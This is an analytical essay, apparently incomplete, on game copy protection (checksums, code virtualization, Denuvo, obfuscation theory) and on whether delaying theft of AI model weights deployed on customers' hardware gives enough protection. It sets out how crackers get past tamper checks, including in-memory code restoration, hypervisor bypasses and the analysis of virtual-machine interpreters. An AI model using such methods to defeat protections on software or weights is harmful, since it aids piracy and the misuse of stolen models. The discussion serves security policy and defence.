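# Copy protection that aims to delay cracks, and whether delay is enough for AI model weights

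## How copy protection slows a cracker, and why it cannot stop one

Copy protection, also called digital rights management (DRM), is the use of technical measures to stop people from using a program or file without the seller's permission. Game publishers adopted it when they still sold games on floppy disks, and hobbyists have been defeating it ever since, mostly by making cracks, which are modified copies of the program with the protection removed or disabled. Once one person has made a crack, anyone can copy it, so the protection has to withstand the most skilled attacker who takes an interest, not just the average customer.

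Few sellers now expect to stop crackers permanently. The Austrian company Denuvo, whose product guards many of the most heavily marketed PC games, said in 2014 that "every protected game eventually gets cracked". It sells anti-tamper software, code that a publisher adds to a program to make its licence checks hard to find, understand and remove. The usual measure of success is the time to crack, the number of days from a game's official release to the first working public crack. Each day of delay is worth money because a game earns most of its revenue in the first weeks after release, known as the sales window.

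Suppliers of AI models face a related problem. A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of learned numbers that training produces, and whoever has the weights can run the model and retrain it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Companies that sell closed models usually keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. But a hospital or a bank may have records that it cannot lawfully send to an outside firm, and a defence ministry may want a model that works on a network with no outside connection. A supplier can offer these customers on-premises deployment, in which the model runs on hardware that the customer owns or controls, so the weights, like a game, are stored on somebody else's machine.

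A thief who copies model weights can use them to cause harm as well as avoid paying for them. The misuse value of stolen weights is how much more harm their holder can do with them than with what is freely available. It depends heavily on the catch-up time, the time until an equally capable open-weight model is available to anyone.

### Why the program has to show its working

A program reaches its buyer as a list of instructions for a processor. The processor can only carry out instructions it can read, so each instruction and the data it uses must be in the machine in readable form when it runs. A buyer who runs the program on their own computer can therefore inspect those instructions and data, whereas outsiders using a program on a company's server see only what goes in and what comes out.

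Security researchers call this the man-at-the-end problem. *VirtSC* (Ahmadvand, Below and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to exploit it. An attacker can edit the program's file on disk, or change the program in memory while it runs, for example with a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting it step by step. The change may be very small, because the program only has to skip its licence key check.

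Encrypting a program does not keep its instructions from an attacker if the program must run without outside help, because it has to come with its own key. The remaining option is to let the attacker read the instructions but make them unintelligible, which programmers call obfuscation. Around 2000, a group of theorists asked whether every program could be obfuscated perfectly.

They found that nobody can. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper that they first presented in 2001, begin with a definition. An obfuscator O turns a program P into a program O(P) that computes the same function and is not unreasonably larger or slower. It must also make O(P) a "virtual black box": whatever an attacker can efficiently work out from the text of O(P), somebody who can only feed inputs to P and look at the outputs could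 efficiently work out too. In symbols, for every efficient attacker A who reads the text there must be an efficient simulator S, limited to running P, such that

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]| ≤ ε,

where ε shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the program grows. The requirement is weak on purpose. It concerns a single yes-or-no answer, and even that turns out to be too much to ask.

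The proof starts with two secret random strings, a and b, each k bits long. Let C be a program that returns b when its input is a, and k zeros otherwise. Let D be a program that runs any program it is given on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b and 0 otherwise. Someone who can only query C and D will almost certainly see only zeros, because getting any other output requires guessing a secret string, with a chance of about 1 in 2^k per attempt. That person cannot tell C from a dummy program that always returns zeros. Someone who has the code of both programs, however garbled, can feed C to D and get a 1. With the dummy in place of C, the answer would almost certainly be 0. The obfuscator cannot prevent this, because it has to preserve what both programs do. Barak and colleagues then extend the result to single programs by joining C and D into one, with a switch that selects between them.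 For circuits, whose inputs have a fixed size, this step takes more work and a standard cryptographic assumption. They also build a family of programs whose entire source code anyone can reconstruct from any program that computes the same function.

The theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs, and the programs in its proof are, by the paper's own account, somewhat contrived. It leaves open whether some useful class of programs has a perfect obfuscator, and whether a weaker guarantee is possible for all programs. It also sets no limit on how long a protection can last, so a licence check in a particular game could hold for a day or for ten years without contradicting it.

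Most of the later work has pursued a weaker guarantee. An indistinguishability obfuscator ensures only that, if two programs do the same thing, nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Barak's *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (2016) recounts how cryptographers proposed the first candidate for a general construction in 2013, and how an early implementation turned a circuit of 16 OR gates into 31 gigabytes of data. *Obfuscation* (2026), by the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik, reports that cryptographers now know how to build such an obfuscator under reasonable assumptions. But its running time grows faster than the tenth power of a security parameter that is normally 100 or more, which means upwards of 10^20 steps, too many to be practical. A faster scheme called diamond iO rests on less tested assumptions, and Vitalik's *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) still rates it infeasible to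 run. Vitalik's *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) describes the most daring approach, which gives up on a clean proof. It pads a circuit with junk and repeatedly swaps small groups of gates for equivalent ones. Researchers hope that enough rounds of attack and repair will produce something trustworthy, as happened with hash functions.

Even if one of these efforts succeeded, it would not amount to copy protection because, as Vitalik points out, people could still copy the obfuscated program. A perfectly obfuscated game gives the same outputs for the same inputs on every computer. To refuse to start on the wrong computer, it needs information about that computer, and an attacker who controls the computer can falsify that information even if the game's code is hidden.

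Commercial obfuscation comes with no proofs or guarantees of security. *Cryptographic obfuscation and ‘unhackable’ software (2014)* describes most of it as roadblocks meant to slow reverse engineers until they give up. Barak, in an informal essay on the theorem, calls this "fuzzy security", in which somebody builds an obfuscator, an industry adopts it, somebody breaks it, and a new one replaces it. That is a poor record for cryptography, but it may be good enough for a seller who needs a few weeks of protection, depending on how long each obfuscator takes to break.

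### Checks that overlap and effects that come late

The best account of a deliberate attempt to delay crackers is *Keeping the Pirates at Bay*, in which Gavin Dodd (2001), a programmer at Insomniac Games, describes how the studio protected *Spyro: Year of the Dragon*. The previous game, *Spyro 2: Ripto's Rage*, came out on PlayStation in 1999 with good copy protection, but crackers broke it in a little over a week. For the sequel, the team assumed from the start that nothing is uncrackable and tried to delay crackers as long as it could.

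*Spyro 2* had checked only that the player was using an original disc. The sequel also checked whether anyone had altered the game. It used checksums, numbers that a program calculates from a block of data and compares with the values it expects. Checksums were designed to catch accidental errors, so they are easy to defeat on purpose. The simplest kind just adds up the data. If the data is 4, 7, 2 and 9, the sum is 22. A cracker who needs to change the 7 to a 5 can keep the sum at 22 by raising the 9 to 11. But a second checksum that adds only the two middle numbers will then come to 7 instead of 9. Dodd used a better type of checksum, but the same remedy. He ran several over the same code, each starting at a different point and moving through the data in steps of a different size, so that a correction that preserved one result would change another.

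He also used this weakness himself. A few well-chosen bits can bring a checksum to any value, so he could place such bits in the middle of the code to make its checksum equal a number fixed in advance. He could then store the expected value inside the code it protected.

A cracker who cannot fool a check will try to delete it, so the checks had to be numerous and hard to spot. Dodd put slightly different copies of the checksum code in many places among the ordinary game code, so that a cracker could not remove them all by deleting a single routine. The game loaded its code in sections, and the sections checked each other. When one of them found a change, it corrupted data in the core of the game so that every later checksum would fail too. The player might then see a fault far from the check that caused it.

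The game's response to a change mattered as much as detecting it. If the game had stopped at once, the cracker would have known where to look. Dodd assumed that crackers do not play much of the games they crack, so he made the damage gradual and hard to notice. Players of *Year of the Dragon* collect eggs and gems to open later levels, and an altered copy removed some of them, usually from levels other than the current one. Some altered copies also crashed in odd ways, and those of the European version switched languages at random. The game had four layers of protection, including the disc check.

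A working crack took over two months to appear, and one for the European version took another month. Before then, crackers released several that did not work, and people who had copied the game argued over whether the crack or their disc was at fault. The crackers apparently spent a good deal of time playing the game to make sure the final crack worked before releasing it. The protection took one Insomniac programmer three to four weeks, a little under two percent of the programming budget, after some months of occasional thought. It also added an hour to the two hours needed to prepare a disc, and it made debugging miserable because the programmers' debugging tools set it off. The worst fear was a false alarm, which would have given a paying customer a game that gradually broke.

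Two months is much longer than one week, but the comparison covers only two games and comes from Dodd, who built the better defence. Dodd also saw that strong protection can attract crackers, because a hard target is more fun and brings more prestige. The group that finally cracked the better-protected game thanked its programmers for the entertainment.

The disc check needed the drive to itself for about ten seconds, too long to repeat during play, so it ran only once, when the console started. Dodd guesses that the crackers got past that check and then restored the original code in memory, so every later checksum passed. If he is right, they never had to defeat the checksums, the elaborate part of the protection, because these verified only the code and not whether the disc check had taken place.

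### Code virtualization

Another weakness of these checks is that they consist of ordinary instructions. Ahmadvand and colleagues note that an attacker can search a program for the patterns such instructions form. In code virtualization, a tool replaces the ordinary instructions in parts of the program with a private instruction set that no processor can run directly, and adds an interpreter to run the rewritten code.

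A toy licence check shows the effect. In its original form it might read:

```
compare the stored code with the code computed for this machine
if they differ, go to REFUSE
load the game
REFUSE: show an error and quit
```

Anyone who finds these lines can see what they do, and can see that everything hangs on the second one. After virtualization the same check might look like this:

```
50713  0  1  2  8846  2  8  31090  60418
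```

Where the check used to be, the program now has only a jump to the interpreter, which reads the numbers one operation at a time and tracks its position, starting from 0. The first number is 50713, which in this program, and perhaps in no other, means "compare two memory slots and write 1 in a third if they match, 0 if they do not". The next three numbers give the slots. The number at position 4 is 8846, which means "if this slot holds 0, jump". Here the slot is number 2 and the destination is position 8. If the two codes matched, the interpreter continues to position 7, where 31090 loads the game. If not, it jumps to position 8, where 60418 shows the error.

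The numbers are made up, but the layout resembles that of VirtSC, a research system by Ahmadvand and colleagues that gives every operation a random 16-bit number. According to *XuanJia* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), real tools also split each original instruction into several smaller steps, such as loading, calculating and storing, and often encrypt the resulting list, so the interpreter has to decrypt it as it goes. The paper lists VMProtect, Code Virtualizer and Obsidium among the commercial products that work this way.

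A cracker now has to learn the interpreter's language before reading the check, which means finding the interpreter's parts. *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code through Automated Data Generation* (2026) lists these as a counter that holds the current position, a dispatcher that reads the next operation, and handlers that carry the operations out. The check is also awkward to change. In VirtSC, all the "jump if 0" operations in a function share one handler, so a cracker who alters the handler to get past the licence check also alters every other such jump in that function. The list of numbers can also contain checksum operations that verify other lists, which combines virtualization with Dodd's method.

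All of this can be analysed. The simplest interpreters run as a loop that fetches an operation, looks it up and carries it out, and *A Core-Structure-Based Automated Analysis Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Deobfuscation* (2026) explains that researchers learned to recognise the loop and work outwards from it. Makers of commercial tools responded by removing the central loop, so the handler for each operation now works out where to go next. Other clues are harder to remove because the operating system needs them. When a program hits an error, Windows or Linux has to consult tables that describe how the program's functions are laid out, and it can read them only in a standard format. Zou and colleagues found that VMProtect and Code Virtualizer leave these tables readable, so an attacker can see where functions begin and end even though the tool has hidden their contents. Their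 own system, XuanJia, replaces the tables with decoys.

Virtualization slows a program because, for each operation, the interpreter has to fetch a number, decode it, find the handler, collect the values and store the result, where the processor would have needed one instruction. Ahmadvand and colleagues tested VirtSC on 25 real programs. The checksums alone slowed the programs by 43 percent on average when they covered all of the code, and virtualization added what they call large overheads. They consider the slowdown tolerable when a developer protects only part of a program, such as the licence check.

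Some invented but plausible figures show why. If virtualization makes a routine fifty times slower, one that took a hundredth of a millisecond now takes half a millisecond. Players won't notice the delay if the routine runs once while a level loads. But running it forty times for every image on the screen takes 20 milliseconds, and a game that shows 60 images a second has less than 17 milliseconds for all the work on each one. So developers virtualize code that seldom runs, even though a check that runs only once appears to have been the weakness in *Year of the Dragon*'s protection. The slowdown also limits what the method could do for an AI model. A computer has to work through a large share of the weights for each word the model produces, so they can't be hidden in a part that is seldom used.

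### Denuvo

The company that combined these methods began as DigitalWorks, a part of Sony's disc-manufacturing business that had developed SecuROM, an older system that tied games to their original discs. Its managers bought the business out, renamed it Denuvo and began work on a new product in 2014. That September, the football game *FIFA 15* became the first to use it. Irdeto, a larger security company, bought Denuvo in January 2018.

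Denuvo relies on a server instead of the disc that SecuROM used. Such a token scheme works roughly as follows. When the customer first starts the game, it collects details of the computer, such as the type of processor, and condenses them into a fingerprint. It sends the fingerprint to the seller's server, which confirms the purchase and returns a token that fits only that fingerprint. Later the game takes the fingerprint again and checks it against the token. If someone copies the game and its token to another computer, the token won't match that computer's fingerprint.

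Tokens have an advantage over licence keys because the method for making tokens never leaves the server, which keeps at least that secret from the attacker. But the customer's machine still checks the token. The protection can also inconvenience honest customers, since Denuvo allows five devices per licence in any 24 hours, and a new processor or a firmware update can make an old computer count as a new device.

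Denuvo then protects the test by mixing it into the game. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, Denuvo's virtual machine runs parts of the game's code, so a cracker cannot simply cut out the protection and keep the rest. The developer has to choose which parts the virtual machine runs, often in the last weeks before release, and a bad choice can undo weeks or months of work spent making the game faster. Players have long blamed Denuvo for stuttering, but the company denies that it affects performance.

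This mixing also explains why crackers have had to start more or less afresh on each new game. The protected functions differ from title to title, and the private instruction set can too. VirtSC gives every function its own interpreter so that understanding one does not help an attacker with the next. Denuvo does not publish its design, so outsiders cannot be sure how far it does something similar. The evidence from crackers is mixed. Their cracks come out one title at a time, and Denuvo's September 2026 complaint against an anonymous cracker called voices38 lists 26 separate games. But Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that voices38 had released cracks for five of them on one day that month. Those cracks may have accumulated before release, but it seems at least as likely that much of what a cracker learns from one Denuvo game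 helps with the next.

A protection company most fears a class break, an attack that defeats every product using its system and not only one title. Making each game different defends against this as long as the attack goes through the game's code, but an attack doesn't have to. A crack, in the strict sense, removes or disables the protection in the program itself, as the releases of voices38 do. A bypass leaves the protection in place and gives it false answers so that the program runs. Someone who has a valid token and can make any computer report the matching fingerprint does not have to understand the private instruction set. Cracks and bypasses require different work and put the user at different risk, so the time to a bypass should be counted separately from the time to crack.

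Denuvo is exposed to this because it installs no drivers and runs with the same limited rights as any other application, according to Tom's Hardware. Its customers would probably approve of that choice, but it means that all the information Denuvo gets about the computer passes through software the owner can replace. This includes a hypervisor, which runs beneath the operating system and can control what information programs receive about the machine.

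## The case for and against protecting only the first weeks of sales

Denuvo has good reason not to promise much, because its product runs on machines that its opponents control, and its staff have kept to the position they took in 2014. In 2016 a spokesperson told Kotaku that the goal was to keep a game free of piracy in the first sales window. In *Denuvo*, an August 2018 interview in GamesIndustry.biz, sales director Elmar Fischer said more bluntly, "there is no uncrackable product. But what we do is protect the initial sales".

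Denuvo had stated the same aim earlier, when its protection was holding up, which suggests the aim was not just an excuse for the several games that crackers had since broken in under a week. In January 2016 the Chinese cracking group 3DM predicted that there might be no more pirated PC games in two years. Doug Bone of the publisher Square Enix told Game Developer that the firm would like to think so, but that a crack could still feel like a matter of time. Thomas Goebl, a director at Denuvo, was more cautious in the same article and said the focus was on the initial sales window.

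The argument for delay is that big games must recover their costs quickly. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Denuvo respond to their rep for tanking games* (October 2024), Denuvo's product manager, Andreas Ullmann, said that budgets run to hundreds of millions, which publishers pay up front and need to earn back within a few weeks of release, so they look for "something like an insurance". The risk, Goebl said in MCV's *Denuvo on fighting the war against piracy* (2016), is that once a pirated version exists, the publisher has to compete with a free copy of its own game. Goebl also said that crackers break an unprotected title before launch, and Fischer said that they remove ordinary DRM at once, using generic methods that need no manual effort. If they are right, a publisher that turns down temporary protection is left with no protection.

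Delaying a crack is supposed to win sales from impatient players. Some people will never pay, but others who would like a free copy may buy the game rather than wait. Lucas Catranis, who ran the anti-piracy side of Denuvo's parent company Irdeto, pointed to the growing impatience of users on CrackWatch, a site where people wait for cracks. On this reasoning, delaying a crack for six weeks, as happened with *Inside* in 2016, counts as a success, and MCV judged it so. Some of the benefit can outlast the first crack, because Denuvo also tries to delay cracks of a game's updates, as its chief executive, Reinhard Blaukovitsch, told PCGamesInsider.biz in 2017. A pirate may then be stuck with a version that lacks the latest features and fixes.

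### Removing the protection after launch

Many publishers later remove the protection, as one would expect if only the first weeks of sales matter. PC Gamer's *'It even breaks my heart a bit'* (2024) describes launching with Denuvo and then patching it out as common practice. One likely reason is to save money, since Tom's Hardware mentions reports that Denuvo charges by the month or by the activation, and those charges stop when the software is removed. Ullmann said that the company lets its clients choose the date because they have the sales figures and can work out when the protection no longer pays for itself.

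The practice is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because many publishers removed Denuvo only after it had failed. Bethesda sold *Rage 2* with Denuvo on Steam, the largest shop for PC games, and without it in its own shop. Crackers used the unprotected version, and two days later Bethesda removed Denuvo from the Steam version. According to Tom's Hardware, a crack, a DRM-free version or an outcry from players can explain most removals. Publishers can also have other motives. DSOGaming's *Denuvo explains why its anti-tamper tech was removed from DOOM* reports that Denuvo's maker mentioned the wish to sell a game in shops that accept only DRM-free titles. The company also denied rumours of special refunds, which limits the comparison with insurance, since an insurer pays out after a loss.

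Ullmann said in 2024 that pirates usually had to wait until the publisher removed the protection. That was a fair description when only one or two people were cracking current versions of Denuvo, but the hypervisor bypass has since made it out of date.

### Safes and travelling programs

Safe makers were selling protection that only delays an attack long before software makers were. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) sorts safes into classes such as TL-15 and TL-30. According to the dealer Safe & Vault Store, the number is the net working time, in minutes, that the safe must withstand an attack with tools. A safe that can eventually be opened is still useful if it holds until the guard or the police arrive, so a sensible buyer chooses one based on how long that will take.

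Fritz Hohl, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, applied the idea to software in 1998 and called it the time-limited blackbox. He wanted to protect mobile agents, which are programs that travel from one computer to another on their owner's behalf, for instance to compare flight prices. An airline whose computer runs such an agent could read its data or tamper with it. Hohl proposed obfuscating the agent so that understanding it takes time, and giving it an expiry date. After that date, the agent and some of its data become invalid and it can no longer move or interact with other programs, so an attacker who understands it only after that date gains nothing of value.

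The scheme depends on knowing how long the obfuscation will hold, and two years later Hohl (2000), in *A Framework to Protect Mobile Agents by Using Reference States*, doubted that anyone could compute this. It was also not yet known whether any obfuscation was hard enough. Hashmi and Brooke (2008), in *Towards Time Limited Secure Agent Execution on Malicious Host*, proposed to calculate the interval by putting a limit on the computing resources an attacker might have. That could work for an attack that takes a known amount of computation, but it seems much less suited to a cracker who studies the code for a week and then notices a weakness.

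Denuvo's promise is less definite than a safe's rating or the time limit on Hohl's agent. A safe earns its rating in a test, but Denuvo has not publicly committed to a number of days. Hohl's agent becomes useless on a fixed date, whereas a stolen game works as well in its tenth year as on its first day. Only the eagerness of people who would have paid full price fades, so the case for delay in games depends on a claim about customers that the technology does not guarantee.

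### One copy supplies everyone

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, makes the best-known argument against copy protection. It uses "darknet" for all the ways people share digital content, from file-sharing networks to discs handed between friends. The argument rests on three assumptions: some fraction of users will obtain any widely distributed item in a form they can copy, people will copy an item if they can and if it interests them, and fast connections link users to each other. It follows that every popular item leaks sooner or later, and that one leak is enough to supply everybody.

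Making the protection too hard for most people to crack helps little. Suppose, for example, that only one buyer in 100,000 has the skill and patience to crack a certain game. If a million people buy it, about ten of them can crack it, and the chance that none can is roughly 1 in 22,000.

Biddle and colleagues also argued that protection can reduce sales. An unprotected song from a shop is worse than the pirated copy only in price, but copy protection makes it less useful too. They concluded that a vendor would probably earn more from unprotected files, and that anyone competing with the darknet has to do so on "convenience and low cost rather than additional security".

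Denuvo's people accept most of this. Goebl's remark about competing with a free version of the same game is close to the Microsoft paper's argument. But they point to the time before the first crack, when the darknet has no copy to spread. The paper's assumptions imply that a leak will happen, but not when, and a publisher who earns most of a game's revenue in the first month may not care about a leak in the third. Biddle and colleagues also saw that speed matters. They wrote that even sophisticated DRM would be useless if everyone could share everything instantly, while even weak DRM would be highly effective among small isolated groups. They called for studies of how fast copies spread between those extremes. Connections have improved so much since 2002 that copies now probably spread too fast to add much delay, so nearly all of the delay has to come from the protection itself.

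I think this reply succeeds against the argument as the engineers stated it, with one exception. They allowed for items that leak before any protection applies, and no lock can delay those. *Rage 2* is an example, since protecting one version was useless while an unprotected one was on sale elsewhere. Electronic Arts avoided a similar problem in 2024 with *Dragon Age: The Veilguard*. Because the game had no Denuvo, the company did not let customers download the files before launch, presumably to keep crackers from getting them early, which would also delay a crack, if only by a day or two.

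The argument covers only mass-market goods, sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people. Biddle and colleagues explicitly excluded military and industrial secrets, and thought goods sold to companies were at less risk because companies mostly try to obey the law.

### What paying customers put up with

Game Informer's *Game Piracy Isn't Dead, But It Is On Life Support* (2016) observes that measures against piracy have burdened legitimate customers more than pirates since the code wheels and word hunts of early game manuals. Delaying cracks does not change this and may make it look worse, because the pirate waits a few weeks and then plays a copy with the checks disabled, while the customer's copy keeps running them until the publisher removes them.

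The clearest case is *Resident Evil Village*, which the publisher Capcom released in 2021. Players noticed that a cracked version seemed to run better than the one on sale, so Digital Foundry, which measures game performance, compared them. PC Gamer's *The cracked version of Resident Evil Village runs better, testing confirms* reports that the two mostly performed identically, but that the version on sale stuttered where the cracked one did not, particularly in combat, such as when a zombie lunged at the player.

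Capcom had used its own DRM together with Denuvo, and each company's statement left room for the other to be at fault. Stanton reports in *Capcom promises patch for Resident Evil Village stuttering issue* that Denuvo said it had run the game with and without its software on several machines and found no difference, and that it could not comment on Capcom's part. Capcom spoke only of "PC performance issues". For a while pirates had a better version of the game than buyers did, until Capcom released a patch that changed, among other things, how the game used Denuvo. GameSpot's *Digital Foundry Concludes Resident Evil Village's Anti-Piracy Stuttering Is Fixed Now* reports that the stutter was gone but buyers still had no explanation. A plausible one is that Capcom's checks ran often and Denuvo's protection made each of them slower. If so, a test that left Capcom's checks in both versions might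 have missed the problem.

Irdeto maintains that such cases are rare. TweakTown's *Denuvo Anti-Tamper DRM creators want to prove it doesn't impact performance* quotes a 2023 interview in which Steeve Huin, who ran Irdeto's games business, said there is "no perceptible impact on gameplay". Ullmann conceded one exception, the fighting game *Tekken 7*, whose director had blamed "Anti-tamper 3rd party middleware", according to The Next Web (2020). Ullmann said the developers had chosen the wrong part of the code to protect, though in 2018 Fischer had blamed the complexity of the game. Ullmann added that Denuvo protects 60 to 70 games a year and that a handful at most have suffered.

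Independent tests have had different results. In 2018 PC Gamer found no difference in *Final Fantasy 15* with and without Denuvo. That December, Joel Hruska of the technology site ExtremeTech compared several games and found significantly higher frame rates and shorter loading times without it. Both results may well be right, because each developer chooses which code to virtualize, so a result for one game is weak evidence about another. A patch that removes Denuvo may also change other things, which complicates the comparison.

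Ullmann also argued that a cracked version cannot run faster, because cracks leave all of Denuvo's code in place and add more. But a larger program can do less work if the added code lets the game skip a slow check that it would otherwise repeat many times a minute. His claim also does not fit what Digital Foundry measured, unless all of that stutter came from Capcom's own DRM.

The company could settle much of this, since it usually has both the protected and the unprotected version of a game. TechPowerUp's *Denuvo Setting Up Benchmarking System, Attempting to Disprove Performance Shortfalls* (2023) reports that Irdeto was planning benchmarks for this purpose in July 2023. Fifteen months later, Ullmann was still only considering whether to invite a group such as Digital Foundry to the Salzburg office. The reasons were understandable: publishers would have to agree, an unprotected copy is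 too sensitive to hand out, and nobody would believe figures from Denuvo itself. But customers still have to rely on the company's own claims.

Denuvo has drawbacks besides its effect on speed. Its device limit hardly affects most players, but it hinders reviewers who test a game on one processor after another, which makes independent measurements harder. Its dependence on an activation server is a more serious problem. In November 2021 several recent games with Denuvo stopped working for people who had paid for them, reportedly because the company had let a domain name expire. Fully cracked copies did not need the server. In the same month Denuvo proved incompatible with a new generation of Intel processors, and the fault lasted into the winter for some games.

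Any game that still has Denuvo when the activation servers close for good will stop working on new machines, and Tom's Hardware expects such games to be hard to archive. The vendor says publishers may remove the protection whenever they like. When Rock Paper Shotgun asked whether publishers should publicly commit to doing so, Ullmann left that decision to the publishers. This does little to help people who own a game whose publisher has gone out of business and can't issue a patch.

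The objection about old games is really to copy protection that stays on after it has served its purpose, not to delay as an aim. Somebody who believes that only the first weeks matter should agree with it. Hohl's agent had an expiry date, and a game's copy protection could have one too, with the publisher promising at launch that the checks will end after, say, six months. An expiry date would not answer the objections about lost speed and failed activations, because those problems also affect customers during the sales window, when they pay the most.

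Denuvo's remaining defence is that customers benefit indirectly. Ullmann told PC Gamer that a game that earns more gets more updates and is more likely to have a sequel, and that some great games might never exist without protection. Ullmann added, "I don't have any proof for it."

### Service instead of locks

Some sellers think that fighting piracy with copy protection is a mistake. The Polish studio CD Projekt Red released *The Witcher 3*, one of the biggest games of 2015, with no built-in protection. Its co-founder Marcin Iwiński has said that winning pirates over, for instance with lower prices in poorer countries, works better than fighting them. Alex Nichiporchik of the small publisher tinyBuild told MCV much the same after releasing piracy figures for its game *Punch Club*. He thinks DRM and anti-tamper software "cripple" a game, and that the solution is better translations and regional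 prices. The shop GOG sells mostly games without DRM, and TechPowerUp cites it as a counterexample to Denuvo's claims. Gabe Newell, the head of Valve, which owns Steam, is the best-known advocate of the view that piracy is largely a service problem.

The argument has some support from outside games. GamesIndustry.biz points to the decline of sites for pirated films once services such as Netflix made it easy to pay. Biddle and colleagues recall that programs requiring a dongle, a small device the customer had to plug in to start the program, lost sales to rivals without one.

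Goebl agreed that "service is everything" and that good games sell well, but held that some people will not pay for any service while a free copy is available. Blaukovitsch described Denuvo as one piece of a puzzle that can also include regional prices. This seems right to me, since a publisher can offer fair prices and good translations and still protect a game for its first month. Most Steam games that use Denuvo already combine Valve's service with Irdeto's protection. Those who argue that good service makes protection unnecessary would need to show that protection adds nothing to the sales of a game that people already find easy to buy. *The Witcher 3* can't show that, because nobody knows how it would have sold with protection. The example on the other side, *The Witness*, is also inconclusive. It had no protection, and its developer, Jonathan Blow, said it was heavily pirated at launch,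 but that doesn't necessarily mean it lost many sales.

### The facts in dispute

Some players object on principle to any lock on something they have bought, but most of the dispute is about things that could be measured. One is how many people who would have taken a free copy will pay if they have to wait for one. Fischer admitted that "it's really tough to tell", but argued that even a small percentage of so many pirates would raise revenue dramatically. Another is how many people refuse to buy a game because it has Denuvo. Ullmann cites a 2024 study which estimated that an early crack costs about a fifth of revenue, but every game in that study had the protection, so it cannot show how many customers the protection drove away.

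The slowdown caused by copy protection is the easiest effect to measure, because someone both sides trust only needs to test the same version of a game with and without the software. It is harder to tell how quickly sales fall after release, and whether they fall at the same rate for a yearly football game as for one that players discover slowly. A delay is worth paying for only if it reliably covers the first weeks of sales, and a publisher has to decide before launch, without knowing whether the crack will take a day or a year.

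## The case for and against accepting a delay for model weights

A game publisher can tolerate a crack in the third month because it has already earned most of the money it will make from the game. A supplier of model weights has no comparable date after which a theft matters much less. A thief can use a stolen model for years and may harm people who have never dealt with the supplier. Researchers disagree about whether slowing the spread of dangerous AI capabilities is enough, but they have argued mostly about open-weight releases and national security. None of the main texts compares weights with copy-protected games, so the parallels between the two are inferences.

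### Preparing while a capability is still scarce

The argument for accepting a delay begins with the cost of training a model to a given standard, which falls quickly. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace the fall to two causes: chips perform more calculations per dollar, and better training methods need fewer calculations. If f_h converts dollars into calculations and f_a converts calculations into performance, then spending i dollars on training buys a performance of

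p = f_a(f_h(i)),

and both functions improve over time. The number of calculations a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021. The number needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. If both rates applied to a model that cost $100 million to train, a rival could match it for about $8 million two years later, and for about $600,000 after four years. Language models need not follow image classifiers, but one early case came close. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price.

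The same trend also helps the biggest spenders, because a fixed budget buys a better model each year. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect a dangerous capability to appear first at a few large companies and reach everyone else later. They call the time in between the "critical period". Copy protection on the weights can keep theft from ending that period early, but the period will still end when others train an equally capable model themselves.

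In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this gap an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare. Toner accepts that AI may make it much easier to hack a power grid or release a new pathogen, and that a single attack could kill thousands or even millions of people. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must keep models with these capabilities out of circulation indefinitely.

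Toner argues that tracking the most advanced models is feasible because only a few organisations can afford the computing clusters that train them. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough for the attack, and the cost of that level of capability keeps falling. Something that required a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which bomb-makers need less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch the enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that controls on nuclear weapons, though enormously costly, were at least partly enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, and that AI has no such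 physical bottleneck.

Toner would use the buffer for measures such as helping power and water companies improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, though she leaves the choice to specialists. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts such measures by the point at which they interrupt the harm. If a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff, for example, the company can make staff addresses harder to find, train staff to recognise the emails, or keep some false documents on its servers so that a thief who gets in learns less. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) favours AI systems that learn the pattern of normal activity and respond to departures from it.

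Locks can still be useful because anything that postpones wide availability lengthens the buffer. Toner values the current lag of months or years between new closed models and their open equivalents. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages for the same reason. A lock that kept weights safe on a customer's premises for a year would fit both proposals.

However, extra time helps little if nobody uses it, and in this respect weights compare badly with games. A game publisher earns money during the sales window without further effort, whereas a hospital has to use the delay to replace equipment and train people. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on what it knew about smoking. Defenders may also be able to do little about some threats. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable AI model for predicting protein structure may not easily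 find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one.

Toner concedes that a buffer may turn out too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation better at hacking. She replies that indefinite restriction would be ineffective and would damage people's freedom. This is a good argument against a permanent ban, but it does not show that a delay is enough. Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to restrict capabilities that defenders cannot counter. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, likewise expect restrictions on some capabilities to become increasingly necessary. Anderljung is also the senior author of the paper on adaptation, so adaptation and restriction are evidently compatible.

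Toner does not address the problem that theft can be secret. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, defenders know that the buffer for its capabilities has ended. A thief has no reason to announce the theft, and a secret theft ends the buffer for one attacker while everyone else believes there is still time.

### A theft that nobody can undo

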